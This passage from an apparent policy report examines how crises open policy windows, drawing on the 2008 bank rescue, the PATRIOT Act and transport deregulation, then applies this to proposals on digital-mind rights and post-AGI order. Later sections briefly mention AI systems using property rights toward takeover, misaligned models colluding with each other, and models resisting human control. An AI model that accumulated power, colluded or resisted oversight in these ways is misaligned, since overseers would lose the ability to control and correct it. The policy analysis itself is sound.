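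They identify four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to lasting reform.

- **Framing.** Leaders can describe an incident as one organisation's mistake or as a danger to everyone, and the second description justifies a much wider range of responses.
- **Legitimate authority.** Someone has to be able to act quickly, and others have to accept their right to do so.
- **Existing institutions.** Decisions need laws, forums or emergency procedures to carry them out. Crises speed up the use of these but rarely create them.
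- **Aligned incentives.** Enough powerful people must want the reform to last once the alarm has passed.

All four were present in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed and credit froze in every major economy, so governments had a common interest in acting. Officials understood how losses spread from one bank to another. Central banks and finance ministries already had the necessary powers and used them for emergency loans, guarantees and, in the United States, a bank rescue. Governments later agreed on stricter international rules for bank capital and turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. But rich countries dominated the institutions that wrote the rules, and poorer countries also hurt by the crisis had little say in them.

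The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a much narrower effect. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical reputation allowed it to coordinate the response with private companies. Afterwards the government centralised its handling of cyber crises and formally added cyber risks to its central emergency planning.

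Little changed internationally after the WannaCry attack. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any international institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism, but their account also suggests other reasons. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and a lone researcher stopped the spread on the first day by buying a web domain, so few governments probably felt an urgent need for a treaty. Governments also blamed a group linked to North Korea, and Wilkinson and colleagues say elsewhere in their report that a crisis is less likely to lead to cooperation when countries can blame a particular actor. One case can't show which of these reasons mattered most. The attack did help clarify that hospitals should be off limits to cyberattacks, a point diplomats could take into UN talks on cyber norms already under way.

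Wilkinson and colleagues also draw different lessons from the two cases about which crises help. They conclude from the financial crisis that comprehensive agreement is most likely when all the major powers are harmed, and from WannaCry that narrow technical crises are easier to coordinate. These could both be true if large shared losses lead to broad agreements while small technical failures lead only to quick repairs, in which case a minor AI accident would probably not produce a treaty.

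### Why reform histories overstate the odds

Most accounts of crises changing policy start with a reform and trace it back to a crisis. For example, Chernobyl led to nuclear safety conventions, and the September 11 attacks led to new aviation security. Such accounts leave out the crises that no reform followed, so they don't show how often crises lead to reform, which someone preparing a proposal needs to know.

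The share of major reforms that follow a crisis can be much higher than the share of crises that lead to major reform. Suppose there are 200 serious crises, of which 20 lead to a major reform, and five more major reforms happen in quiet times. Crises would then be behind 80% of the major reforms, even though only 10% of crises led to one. On these figures, Friedman would be nearly right that only a crisis produces real change, but the next crisis would still be unlikely to produce it.

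The forecaster also has to ask what would have happened without the crisis. Three-quarters of the countries in the disaster study reported progress, so a researcher who looked only at those with bad floods could easily have credited the floods with that progress. Luca and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing states that had a shooting with states that didn't. Wilkinson and colleagues have no such comparison, though they include COVID-19 as a crisis that led to little international reform.

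Petridou and colleagues note that calling an event a crisis is a political act. If people tend to reserve the word for events that got a response, historians' lists of crises will also leave out many events that led to no policy change.

### Elections, sessions and treaty reviews

Some opportunities are scheduled, such as elections, the start of a legislative session and the review of a treaty, so advocates can know in advance when to be ready and who will take part. Legislators in most American states introduce more bills in the first year of each two-year term, a pattern so regular that Luca and colleagues had to adjust for it. Under the Hyogo Framework, most governments reported progress over four scheduled rounds of review, whether or not a disaster had struck. The study can't establish that the reviews caused the progress, because it had no countries without reviews for comparison.

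Nothing about a scheduled meeting forces reluctant participants to agree. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that consensus-based UN negotiations tend to settle on the weakest terms that everyone will accept. Such meetings probably suit measures that are already close to agreement, while a measure that a powerful country or industry is blocking may need a shock.

Scheduled and unpredictable opportunities also interact. A legislature may take months to respond to a shooting that happens the week after it adjourns, but it can put one that happens in the first week of a session straight onto the agenda. WannaCry had what little influence it did on international norms because states already had a UN process for discussing them. Advocates who want to use an unpredictable event therefore have good reason to know the calendar and to have people at the regular meetings.

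### What an AI event might open, and for whom

Some possible AI events would easily meet Birkland's criteria. An AI system that shut down a city's hospitals, or a failed coup that relied on AI, would do sudden, concentrated harm that officials and the public would discover at the same time. Other grand challenges might develop without a moment when everyone noticed, for example if companies gradually built huge numbers of digital minds or a few people gained power a little at a time. Proposals on those subjects depend more on elections, scheduled reviews or a threshold that governments have agreed in advance.

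No study has followed enough AI incidents to show how often they change policy. The closest evidence suggests that a serious incident would almost certainly lead to new bills, but that any particular measure would have well under a 50% chance of becoming law. That chance should be higher after an extreme event, or after one that hurt several major powers at once. Domestic measures also look more likely to succeed than international ones, because several governments have AI safety or security institutes that could gain authority from a crisis, as Britain's cyber centre did, while no international body has comparable power over AI. Companies hold most of the information about how their systems fail, so governments could spend the weeks when policy change is most achievable arguing about what had happened.

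The gun study also suggests that the direction of policy would depend heavily on which party was in power. A government that saw AI mainly as a race with a rival might respond to a devastating AI cyberattack by funding more powerful defensive systems and lifting restrictions on its own companies. Its supporters could present this as the obvious response, much as Florida's legislators did with arming teachers. Advocates of tighter control would then need amendments to the governing party's bill more than a bill of their own.

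## Which ready-made proposals governments take up in a crisis

Even when a crisis opens a policy window, officials turn down most proposals. Kingdon found that specialists start rejecting ideas long before the window opens. The ideas that survive are technically feasible, fit the dominant values, have a tolerable cost and seem likely to be accepted by the public and politicians. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) calls a solution "feasible" if it could work as intended and enough people in the policy network would accept it.

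### How the criteria remove proposals

The American financial crisis of 2008 provides an example of each criterion. Phillip Swagel, then a senior Treasury official, later explained why the department rejected various plans. Swagel (2009) describes a proposal to reduce foreclosures from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. If a lender eased the terms of a mortgage and the borrower still defaulted, the government would cover half the loss. Treasury economists doubted that this was technically feasible in Cairney's sense. They thought lenders would enter the loans most likely to fail and would have a financial reason to foreclose after a six-month waiting period.

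Another plan would have let bankruptcy courts reduce what homeowners owed. It would have cost the government nothing, but the Treasury objected to rewriting signed contracts and expected that future borrowers, especially those on low incomes, would find it harder to get a loan. In March 2008 the economist Martin Feldstein proposed that the government lend money to all homeowners to pay down their mortgages. Treasury staff were interested enough to analyse the idea, but they saw no political support for a programme that would cost so much and mainly help people who were not in trouble.

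The Treasury eventually bought stakes in banks, but this policy was not politically acceptable at first. According to Swagel, a request for money to do it would have won no Republican votes in the House, because opponents would have called it nationalisation. Democrats would not have passed it without Republican votes.

These were the Treasury's own judgements, and others disagreed. The American Bankers Association and several housing groups, for example, supported the FDIC's plan. The criteria can also become easier or harder to meet during a crisis. In April 2008 Treasury staff thought it unimaginable that Congress would approve a $500 billion fund for rescuing banks, but in October it approved $700 billion. Technical feasibility, however, can become harder to achieve, since a plan that takes three months to set up is of little use if banks may fail next week.

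### The Treasury's plan for rescuing banks

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do if the whole banking system ran short of capital. In April, according to *Break the Glass* in Bank Director magazine, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took them to present it to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The memo, which gave the article its title, was meant only for emergencies.

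The memo set out four options and went through more than a dozen versions, but it was not a bill, and the Treasury did not take it to Congress. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), an account by three people who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, gives one reason. If Paulson had asked for emergency powers and Congress had refused, the refusal might have caused the collapse he was trying to prevent.

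Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund to buy "mortgage-related assets" from financial institutions. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and Congress passed an amended one on 3 October. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, says the Treasury drafted the three-page proposal months before the crisis, but seems to be confusing it with the spring memo. The Treasury had the options in advance but wrote the legislation in September.

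Congress kept the $700 billion and the Treasury's wide discretion over how to spend it. It removed a clause that would have stopped courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. It added several layers of oversight, modest limits on executive pay and a rule that any firm selling assets to the government must also give it warrants, which are rights to buy the firm's shares. Swagel complains that the warrants made the planned auctions harder to run, because a bank's bid would reflect the value of both its own shares and the assets.

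By the time the law passed, Treasury staff doubted that buying assets would work. Banks held about $2 trillion of distressed assets, including more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, and even small test auctions would probably have to wait until December. A dollar of new capital, by contrast, could support $8 to $12 of lending. Jester and colleagues had wanted the law to give the Treasury broad authority. The final text let the secretary buy "any other financial instrument", which included bank shares, if he thought it necessary for financial stability and had consulted the Fed chairman.

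Buying stakes in banks was one of the memo's four options, but staff wrote new terms for it between 9 and 13 October. They had been working on a scheme in which the government would match whatever private investors put in, but dropped the matching because by October hardly anyone was investing in banks. The government could not force healthy banks to take its money, so it offered them a cheap deal, and the nine largest accepted on 13 October.

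| Option in the spring memo | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Buy the banks' bad assets | Paulson asked Congress for money to do this, then cancelled the auctions on 12 November |
| Insure the bad assets | The government did this for some assets at Citigroup and Bank of America |
| Buy stakes in the banks | This became the main programme, which had invested $194 billion in 317 institutions by late January 2009 |
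| Refinance risky mortgages with government guarantees | A small programme that Congress created in July 2008 attracted few borrowers, and the Treasury did not expand it as the memo had suggested |

Ten months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) reported that the fund had still not bought any troubled assets from banks. The rescue is a mixed example of a ready-made proposal. The memo contained the policy that the government used, and Swagel says officials already knew its options when they needed them in September. But Paulson first chose a different option from the same memo. If Congress had limited the law to the plan he described in public, the Treasury would have needed a second vote during the panic.

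### Surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act

Much of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance section had circulated in Washington for years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the White House asked Peter Swire, its chief counsellor for privacy, to lead a group from 15 agencies that would update surveillance law for the internet. The resulting bill reached Congress that summer. *Testimony of Professor Peter P. Swire* (Swire, 2005) estimates that it contained "a third or a half" of the new surveillance powers Congress later enacted in Title II of the act. A House committee approved its own version with only one vote against, but Congress ran out of time to pass it.

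Both bills combined new powers with new protections. Investigators could have used a single court order to trace a message across the whole country, instead of going back to a judge for each company that had carried it. In return, judges would have checked the facts behind such orders, and courts would have excluded emails that the police had intercepted illegally, as they already did with phone calls.

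On 13 September 2001, the Senate passed a first set of surveillance measures after about 30 minutes of debate, according to Wong's *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (2005). Attorney General John Ashcroft gave senators a much larger package on 19 September, and President Bush signed the final act on 26 October. While Congress was still debating the package, Swire pointed out in *Administration Wiretap Proposal Hits the Right Issues But Goes Too Far* (2001) that it included the nationwide orders but not the protections from 2000.

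The package also revived ideas that Swire's group had considered and left out. One let investigators monitor a hacker inside a computer system with the owner's consent. The Justice Department had been discussing this since 1999, but Congress had never held a hearing on it. Another made it easier for investigators to obtain stored voicemail. Swire's estimate therefore understates how much of the section already existed as ideas, though the estimate covers only the surveillance powers in a very long act.

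Congress made "substantial modifications and additions" to the Justice Department's draft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act*. *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001* (Leahy 2001), a speech by the Democratic senator who led the negotiations, lists some of them, including more staff on the Canadian border and a ban on using orders for tracing messages to collect their contents. Leahy failed to get judges the power to check the facts behind those orders. Congress also gave some of the new powers an expiry date, which Swire had recommended for any law passed in such a hurry.

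Leahy also reminded the Senate of a vote in 1995, when a Democratic senator had tried to extend emergency wiretaps to terrorism cases. Most Republicans, including then-Senator Ashcroft, voted to block the amendment. Six years later Ashcroft ran the department that wanted such powers, and the country had just suffered the worst terrorist attack in its history. Either change alone might have reversed his position.

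### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to rethink US cyber defences, published more than 80 recommendations, including a law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents to the government. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had used a SolarWinds software update to get into federal agencies and large businesses. The government found out only because a security firm that had also been hacked came forward, which made it easy to argue for compulsory reporting.

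Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. According to gabsherm, the act drew heavily on the commission's work. Four of the commissioners were sitting members of Congress, so they could promote the recommendation themselves.

The act kept the central idea of compulsory reports to the federal cybersecurity agency. Legislators later set the deadlines at 72 hours for a serious incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. They let the agency decide exactly which companies had to report and gave it about three and a half years to write the rules. Even with the recommendation ready, the law came 15 months after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, and by then a ransomware attack had also shut down a major fuel pipeline. During an intelligence explosion, a reporting rule that took five years from recommendation to enforcement could cover companies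 and systems that no longer mattered.

### The invasion of Iraq

Prepared ideas can also do great harm. From the late 1990s the Project for the New American Century, a think tank in Washington, argued that the United States should remove Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq. In 1998 Congress made his removal official policy but did not authorise an invasion. When George W. Bush became president in 2001, several people who shared the think tank's view took senior posts, including Donald Rumsfeld as defence secretary. But they were only one faction. Bush had campaigned against using American troops for nation-building, and Secretary of State Colin Powell was much more cautious.

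Iraq had no part in the attacks of 11 September, but the attacks made the faction's general outlook seem right. If terrorists wanted to kill as many Americans as possible, a hostile government that might give them chemical or biological weapons looked far more dangerous than before. The public was not demanding an invasion of Iraq until the administration began to argue for one. Congress authorised force in October 2002 and the invasion began in March 2003. Inspectors never found the weapons stockpiles the administration had described. About 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

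The idea met most of Kingdon's criteria. The American army could clearly defeat Iraq's, the goal fitted a widespread belief in spreading democracy, and after the attacks both Congress and the public were willing to support it. But a proposal can meet all the criteria even if it doesn't address the event that made it popular or is based on false claims. The army's strength was also little evidence that anyone could govern Iraq afterwards, and officials largely set aside the plans that the State Department had commissioned for doing so.

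A disaster involving AI could have a similar effect. Suppose a terrorist group used an AI system to make a biological weapon. Although this would be deliberate misuse, it might bring influence to people who mainly feared that AI would escape human control and had a plan ready for limiting the training of new models. It might equally help officials who saw AI as a contest with China and wanted to sabotage Chinese data centres. Either plan would be only loosely connected to the attack, and the winning faction might carry it out badly. People who prepare proposals usually worry that nobody will use them, but they should also consider what would happen if their proposals were used in response to an event they weren't designed for.

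It can also damage the people who supported the idea. For more than a decade, the Iraq war hurt politicians who had voted for it, and Barack Obama's opposition to it helped him win the presidency. If a government imposed strict controls on AI in response to a threat that turned out not to exist, voters might distrust the next warning even if it were sound.

### Testing Friedman's claim

John Stuart Mill anticipated Friedman's remark about ideas "lying around." He argued in 1845 that new ideas fade if circumstances don't suit them, and that opportunities for change are lost if nobody has ideas to guide it (Boettke 2020, *The Reception of Free To Choose and the Problem of Tacit Presuppositions*). The claim is hard to disprove when stated loosely, because a historian can find an earlier version of almost any policy. A more useful version is that governments in a crisis adopt plans that someone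 has already worked out, and do little where no such plan exists.

Some events of 2008 support this version. The Bush administration had long wanted stronger powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies central to the mortgage market. Paulson asked for them on 13 July as part of a rescue package, Congress agreed on 30 July, and on 7 September the government used them to take control of both companies. Timothy Geithner, who then ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summed up the period as "Plan beats no plan", which *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* quotes in support of Friedman.

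But officials also invented major policies within days. In mid-September investors rushed to withdraw money from money market funds, which many people had considered as safe as bank accounts. After quick consultations with the industry, the Treasury announced on 19 September that it would guarantee the funds. In October the FDIC guaranteed all new bank debt, a step that Brookings (2018) calls unprecedented. Talks with the FDIC about it began less than a week before the announcement, though Wall Street economists had already been suggesting something similar.

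The improvised debt guarantee and purchase of bank stakes came on the same day, and together they stabilised the banks for a time. Swagel cites research that attributes most of the financial benefit to the debt guarantee. So a government with strong agencies and plenty of money can act without a finished plan, although doing so has drawbacks. Banks complained, reasonably in Swagel's view, that the guarantee for money market funds would draw away their customers. He writes that nearly everything the Treasury did had side effects it had not fully foreseen. Preparation might have reduced these problems, even where the government could reach a decision without it.

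Prepared plans also failed. In March 2008, after many months of work, the Treasury published a blueprint for reorganising financial regulation. When the crisis came six months later, the blueprint was too slow for an emergency. Everyone involved agreed that it was the wrong time to propose such a reorganisation, and staff only checked that the emergency measures did not conflict with it. The auctions for buying bad assets were almost ready to run when Paulson cancelled them because they had become a poor use of limited money.

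A better test would compare all the proposals available in many crises with the ones that governments adopted, but very few people have made that count. According to gabsherm, the government implemented roughly 80% of the Solarium Commission's recommendations over the following five years. That figure is a poor guide to a typical proposal's chances, because Congress created the commission and supplied some of its members, five years is much longer than most policy windows, and a small administrative change counts the same as a major law. The figure also doesn't show how many of the measures would have happened anyway.

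State legislatures passed about one in six of the firearm bills in the study by Luca and colleagues. There seems to be no comparable figure for proposals that think tanks prepared for a crisis, but the rate for an outside group's proposal is probably lower, because every bill already has a legislator behind it. Someone estimating the value of a new AI proposal should assume its chance of adoption is well below one in six unless people in government already support it.

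### Ready texts and powerful authors

Officials may have adopted the 2001, 2008 and 2022 proposals because these were ready, or because the people who wrote them were already in a position to push them through. As gabsherm notes, all three came from relationships inside government, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The best evidence comes from cases where a proposal was ready but its writers weren't well placed, or where well-placed people had no proposal ready.

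Outsiders with developed proposals had little success in 2008. Feldstein had advised presidents and published his plan six months before Lehman failed, but the Treasury did not adopt it. Academic economists called for the government to buy stakes in banks before Paulson did, but Swagel says they helped Paulson mainly by supporting him after he changed his mind. Insiders had much more success, even without a prepared proposal. The FDIC and the Treasury put together the debt guarantee in under a week.

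The surveillance bill of 2000 is a closer comparison, because its new powers and privacy protections were in the same draft and equally ready. By September 2001, Swire and the rest of the Clinton White House had left, while the Justice Department and the FBI, which wanted the powers, were still there. Congress enacted the powers and left out most of the protections. An attack that killed nearly 3,000 people had also increased support for surveillance and reduced support for privacy. But the few protections that did get into the act had a powerful supporter in Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee.

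The advocates of removing Saddam Hussein had a proposal but little power in 1998. By early 2001 they also held senior posts, but this was still not enough. The United States invaded Iraq only after the September 11 attacks had changed what the president was willing to do.

Most of this evidence comes from participants, who may exaggerate their own part. Swagel co-wrote the memo he describes, and Jester and colleagues helped design the programme that replaced the asset purchases. With that caveat, power looks like the stronger of the two explanations. A ready text still helped powerful officials by giving them options they had already discussed and, in the surveillance case, legal language they could reuse within days.

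An outside group should therefore seek a government sponsor who will still be there when the crisis comes. A political appointee may leave after the next election, as Swire did, while career officials and senior legislators often stay much longer. The group should also expect officials to adopt some parts of a package and drop others. If a draft AI law gave the government access to companies' most powerful models in return for strict limits on how officials could use them, security agencies would have a lasting interest in the access. Unless someone with comparable influence defended the limits, a crisis might produce a law without them.

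## How fringe ideas about digital minds and post-AGI orders could become acceptable

Governments had tapped phones and bought shares in banks long before 2001 and 2008, so few officials found those ideas strange when a crisis made them urgent. Legal protection for AI systems has no such history, and neither does a treaty on who holds power once AI can do nearly all human work. A minister who first hears of either idea during an emergency will probably reject it, however good the draft. Advocates might prevent this by slowly getting officials used to the ideas beforehand, a process called softening up.

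### How softening up works

Kingdon, in a passage reproduced on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, lists drafting and promoting bills among the ways specialists try out their ideas. They amend a proposal when people object and then put it forward again, a process he wrote "may be endless".

Much of this work looks like failure at the time. A senator may introduce a bill knowing that it won't get out of committee. But by then someone has put the idea into legal language, committee staff have read it, and opponents have said what they dislike about it, so the next draft can answer their objections.

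Kingdon thought advocates had to soften up the general public, the narrower public that follows a subject, and the specialists. Specialists need to believe that a proposal would work, legislators need to be able to vote for it without looking foolish, and most voters need only tolerate it. Cairney and Zahariadis add that established specialists may resist proposals from less experienced advocates, and that softening up often produces a slimmed-down version of the original idea. They also note that some ideas catch on quickly, though a long wait is common.

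### Twenty years of transport deregulation

Kingdon studied the deregulation of American transport while it was happening. According to Altshuler in *The politics of deregulation*, critics of economic regulation were mostly lawyers concerned with fair procedure until about 1950. Political scientists then argued that companies had captured the agencies that were supposed to control them. In the late 1950s, John Meyer, Merton Peck and other economists argued that railways faced so much competition from newer forms of transport that rules written to restrain a monopoly did more harm than good. Economists soon treated this as settled.

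In 1962 President Kennedy sent Congress a bill to increase competition in surface transport, but it never left committee in either house, and little changed for about fifteen years. In 1978 the economist Thomas Gale Moore recalled Peck telling a 1971 conference that he had attended one on the same theme ten years earlier and looked forward to another in ten years' time.

Although the bills failed, they revealed their opponents to be the regulated companies, which openly defended the rules. That supported the claim that these companies had captured the agencies. Meanwhile, economists who had learned the critique as students were taking senior government jobs and writing reports that called for less regulation.

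Inflation after the 1973 oil crisis gave supporters of deregulation an opening. Altshuler writes that nobody expected deregulation to reduce inflation much, but economists agreed that it would help a little without harming the economy. They could not say the same of price controls or tight money. Conservatives were attacking regulation in general, and consumer groups, which had lost hope of winning more health and safety rules, were willing to join them.

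In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy was looking for an issue for his subcommittee. According to a Harvard Kennedy School case study, the law professor Stephen Breyer suggested looking at the regulatory agencies, starting with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes. Breyer then organised the hearings. They lasted ten days, and the witnesses included Ford administration officials, liberals, conservatives and consumer groups, according to Reason's *The Curious Politics of Deregulation*. A lobbyist for the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, suggested that Kennedy had picked airlines because their defenders were weaker than trucking's.

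Railway bankruptcies helped too. John Barnum, who testified as acting transportation secretary in February 1975, recalls in an article on FindLaw that Congress was about to spend billions rescuing the Penn Central railway and that congressional leaders wanted to avoid "a Penn Central with wings".

President Ford sent Congress a railway bill that May, the first in a series. By July a task force had finished a trucking bill that would have allowed more flexible prices, made it easier for new firms to enter and ended most of the industry's antitrust immunity for rate agreements, according to *Reform of Truck Regulation*, a memo by Lynn, Ford's budget director. Congress passed a minor railway reform in 1976, a major air cargo reform in November 1977 and the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. It did not reform trucking until 1980, when it also passed a larger railway law, according to the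 Cato Institute. The airline law passed about twenty years after the economists' critique appeared, but less than four years after Kennedy's hearings.

Altshuler's chronology suggests that the ideas alone achieved almost nothing until inflation and a conservative revival created demand for them, although he calls the episode one of the clearest examples of the power of ideas in American politics. Because of the softening up, Breyer could find a subject with expert support and credible witnesses on both left and right when Kennedy wanted one. The softening up continued inside the government. When Alfred Kahn became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, he wanted to regulate airlines more efficiently, but within a year he had concluded that this was impossible and that the controls should go.

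Airline deregulation is also a success story, and nobody has counted the ideas that specialists discussed for twenty years without result, so it can't show how often such ideas succeed. It also had advantages that proposals about digital minds lack. Economists agreed on it, and voters could see what they stood to gain. Reformers could also point to a working example, because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were exempt from federal control and charged much lower fares.

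### Proposals for digital minds

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has the most developed short list of ideas. They think the most important work now is to research which rights for digital minds would be desirable and under what conditions, and they do not want advocates to push for as many as possible.

Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals would limit which minds companies may build. A sentient system would have to be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse a task for good reasons, and say that it wanted to leave its situation. Governments might also ban some designs, such as simulations of a living person without that person's consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such rules shouldn't depend on agreement about which systems are conscious, because agreement is unlikely. A law could instead apply to any system with certain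 features, such as lasting memory and stable preferences, though drafters would still have to decide which features count.

Another proposal is a right to leave certain conditions permanently. A human worker who resigns has left, but a company can restart a digital worker from a saved copy as often as it likes, including one made before the worker objected. A right to leave would therefore need a ban on reloading copies that had refused.

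They also suggest legal rights, mostly ones that require others to leave a being alone. These might let a digital mind own property, make contracts with people or other AI systems, and sue someone who harmed it. They discuss a right to be switched off on request and a right not to be tortured, particularly for blackmail.

Property and contract rights would give AI systems lawful ways to build up power, which is a serious risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that some rights could make an AI takeover easier, but they also see a safety benefit, because a system that can pursue its aims openly has less reason to deceive people. Elliott Thornley and MacAskill make a related case, summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, for training AI systems to avoid large gambles with resources. Such a system, if misaligned, might prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of successful rebellion.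 But payment is worth little to a system that can't keep what it earns, so some safety researchers have their own reason to support limited property rights.

Policymakers and the public would need much more persuading on some of these ideas than on others. A ban on simulating living people protects humans, and Tennessee passed a law in 2024 against unauthorised AI imitations of a person's voice. Letting an AI system end a conversation costs a company little. Letting an AI sue its owner would change the basis of the AI business, and the proposal has no obvious supporters outside the small group of people who already worry about AI welfare.

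### Where digital minds stand in late 2026

Companies have moved faster than legislatures. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested giving AI models a button to quit unpleasant tasks, and many people mocked the idea. In August the company let some versions of its model Claude end persistently abusive conversations. This is a limited form of the right to leave, since it closes only one conversation and the user can immediately start another.

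Anthropic has since gone further by promising to keep the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of every model it has released publicly and to interview models before retiring them, according to *禁止虐待Claude* ("Do not abuse Claude", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that the company's AI welfare researcher put the chance that Claude is conscious at about 15%, and that an outside psychiatrist spent 20 hours talking with the model.

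In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, setting out the values and behaviour it wants from the model. The document leaves open whether Claude's interests matter morally but calls the issue "live enough to warrant caution". In October the company announced a usage policy, effective 12 November, that forbids "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. *Is AI conscious?* (Elgan, 2026) quotes the company's assurance that the rule covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or testing. 虎嗅网 points out that the rule appears two paragraphs below a ban on glorifying cruelty to animals.

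That placement suggests that lawmakers could ban cruelty to AI without making it a legal person or settling what it feels. Legislators have protected animals this way for two centuries, without first determining what a fish feels. But they at least agreed that a beaten horse felt pain, and there is no similar agreement about AI.

Reactions have ranged from mockery to organised argument. Elgan, a technology columnist, joked that Anthropic's leaders would end up in robes, chanting in front of a server rack. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and joined Microsoft in 2024, states flatly in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems are not conscious. He argues that a company that trains a model to think it may deserve moral consideration will get one that acts as though it has a right to freedom, and that people may then be unable to control it. He wants public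 debate and shared norms about what companies put in the documents used for this training.

Suleyman's prediction doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, which makes it harder to dismiss than his certainty about consciousness. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) provides some relevant evidence from tests of whether five leading models act as if they care about other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most across seven test environments. It was the most likely to comfort a distressed AI assistant working under it, and to build an exit option for models into an experiment. The researchers warn that such concern could make misaligned systems more likely to help each other. But the study measured how models treated others, and Suleyman's fear is about what they would demand for themselves. It also could not establish that either concern for welfare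 or Anthropic's training documents caused the behaviour.

#### Public and expert opinion

Many Americans already take the idea of digital minds seriously. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, about one in five thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% wanted to ban it. Moral concern for AI and opposition to building digital minds had both risen since 2021.

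The two views are consistent, since someone who thinks a being could suffer has a reason not to create it. For drafters, this means limits on design start with much more support than rights do.

Experts are divided too. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher saw a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's figures were 30% and 60%. In both groups, more people supported welfare protections for such systems than opposed them, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Most people in both groups wanted developers to adopt safeguards now against the risks from such systems. Knowing how AI systems work doesn't make researchers experts on consciousness, so these results fall short of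 the agreement among economists that supported deregulation.

Both surveys predate Anthropic's constitution and the arguments of 2026, so they can't show how people reacted to either.

#### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, along with animals, objects and features of the environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024, with a list that includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient", bar them from owning property or running companies, and forbid people from marrying them.

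The Idaho and Utah laws look more like a response to campaigns to give rivers and lakes legal rights than a backlash against AI welfare, with AI added to the list of things denied legal personhood. Idaho's legislature acted before June 2022, when a Google engineer made headlines by claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient. The Ohio bill is more plausibly a backlash, because it is only about AI and came after Anthropic started its welfare programme. But its sponsor said he was worried about AI systems taking on a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical decisions.

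A ban on AI personhood conflicts directly with letting an AI own property or sue. A legislature could still forbid cruelty, limit designs or require a way to end a conversation, because those rules put duties on companies and users. A proposal would probably have a better chance of surviving in Utah if it were written as a duty of this kind.

### Proposals for a post-AGI order

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. A post-AGI order is the arrangement of power, property and rights after AI can do nearly all human work. Proposals for one include deals between rival states, limits on what a government may do with AI, rules for space, and ways to spread AI wealth. Some have been legal texts for decades, while others are a paragraph in a research paper.

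The bargain in which the United States and China agree to share power, no matter which reaches superintelligence first, has no public treaty text and no known government sponsor. Its domestic counterpart is closer to ordinary politics. Forethought lists work by Stefan Torges on laws and oversight for government use of AI, and by Tom Davidson and colleagues on preventing AI-assisted coups. The measures include checking AI systems for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Officials already audit software and have reasons to avoid relying on a single supplier, so they could adopt many of these measures without accepting any theory about superintelligence.

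Of the areas a post-AGI order would cover, space already has the most law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space but leaves unclear who owns what a company digs up there. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest options ranging from a voluntary norm to a requirement for UN approval or an outright ban on using space resources. The rules could also take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A country that expects to profit from asteroids in the 2030s might accept limits that start only if the stakes become enormous.

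They also propose requiring broad international agreement for missions beyond the Solar System. Few people in space law are thinking about such missions, so negotiators might not object to a clause about them. If so, obscurity would help the proposal more than years of advocacy. The risk is that if nobody noticed the rule, nobody will defend it when someone wants to break it.

How urgent this is depends on how much an early lead in space matters. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, in work summarised by Forethought, give about an 85% chance that growth in space would give the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it would give a decisive advantage. Another proposal on the same list would put a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every interstellar probe, able to overpower the colony the probe founded and enforce a narrow universal code. A diplomat who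 encountered that idea first might take the routine clause on asteroid mining less seriously.

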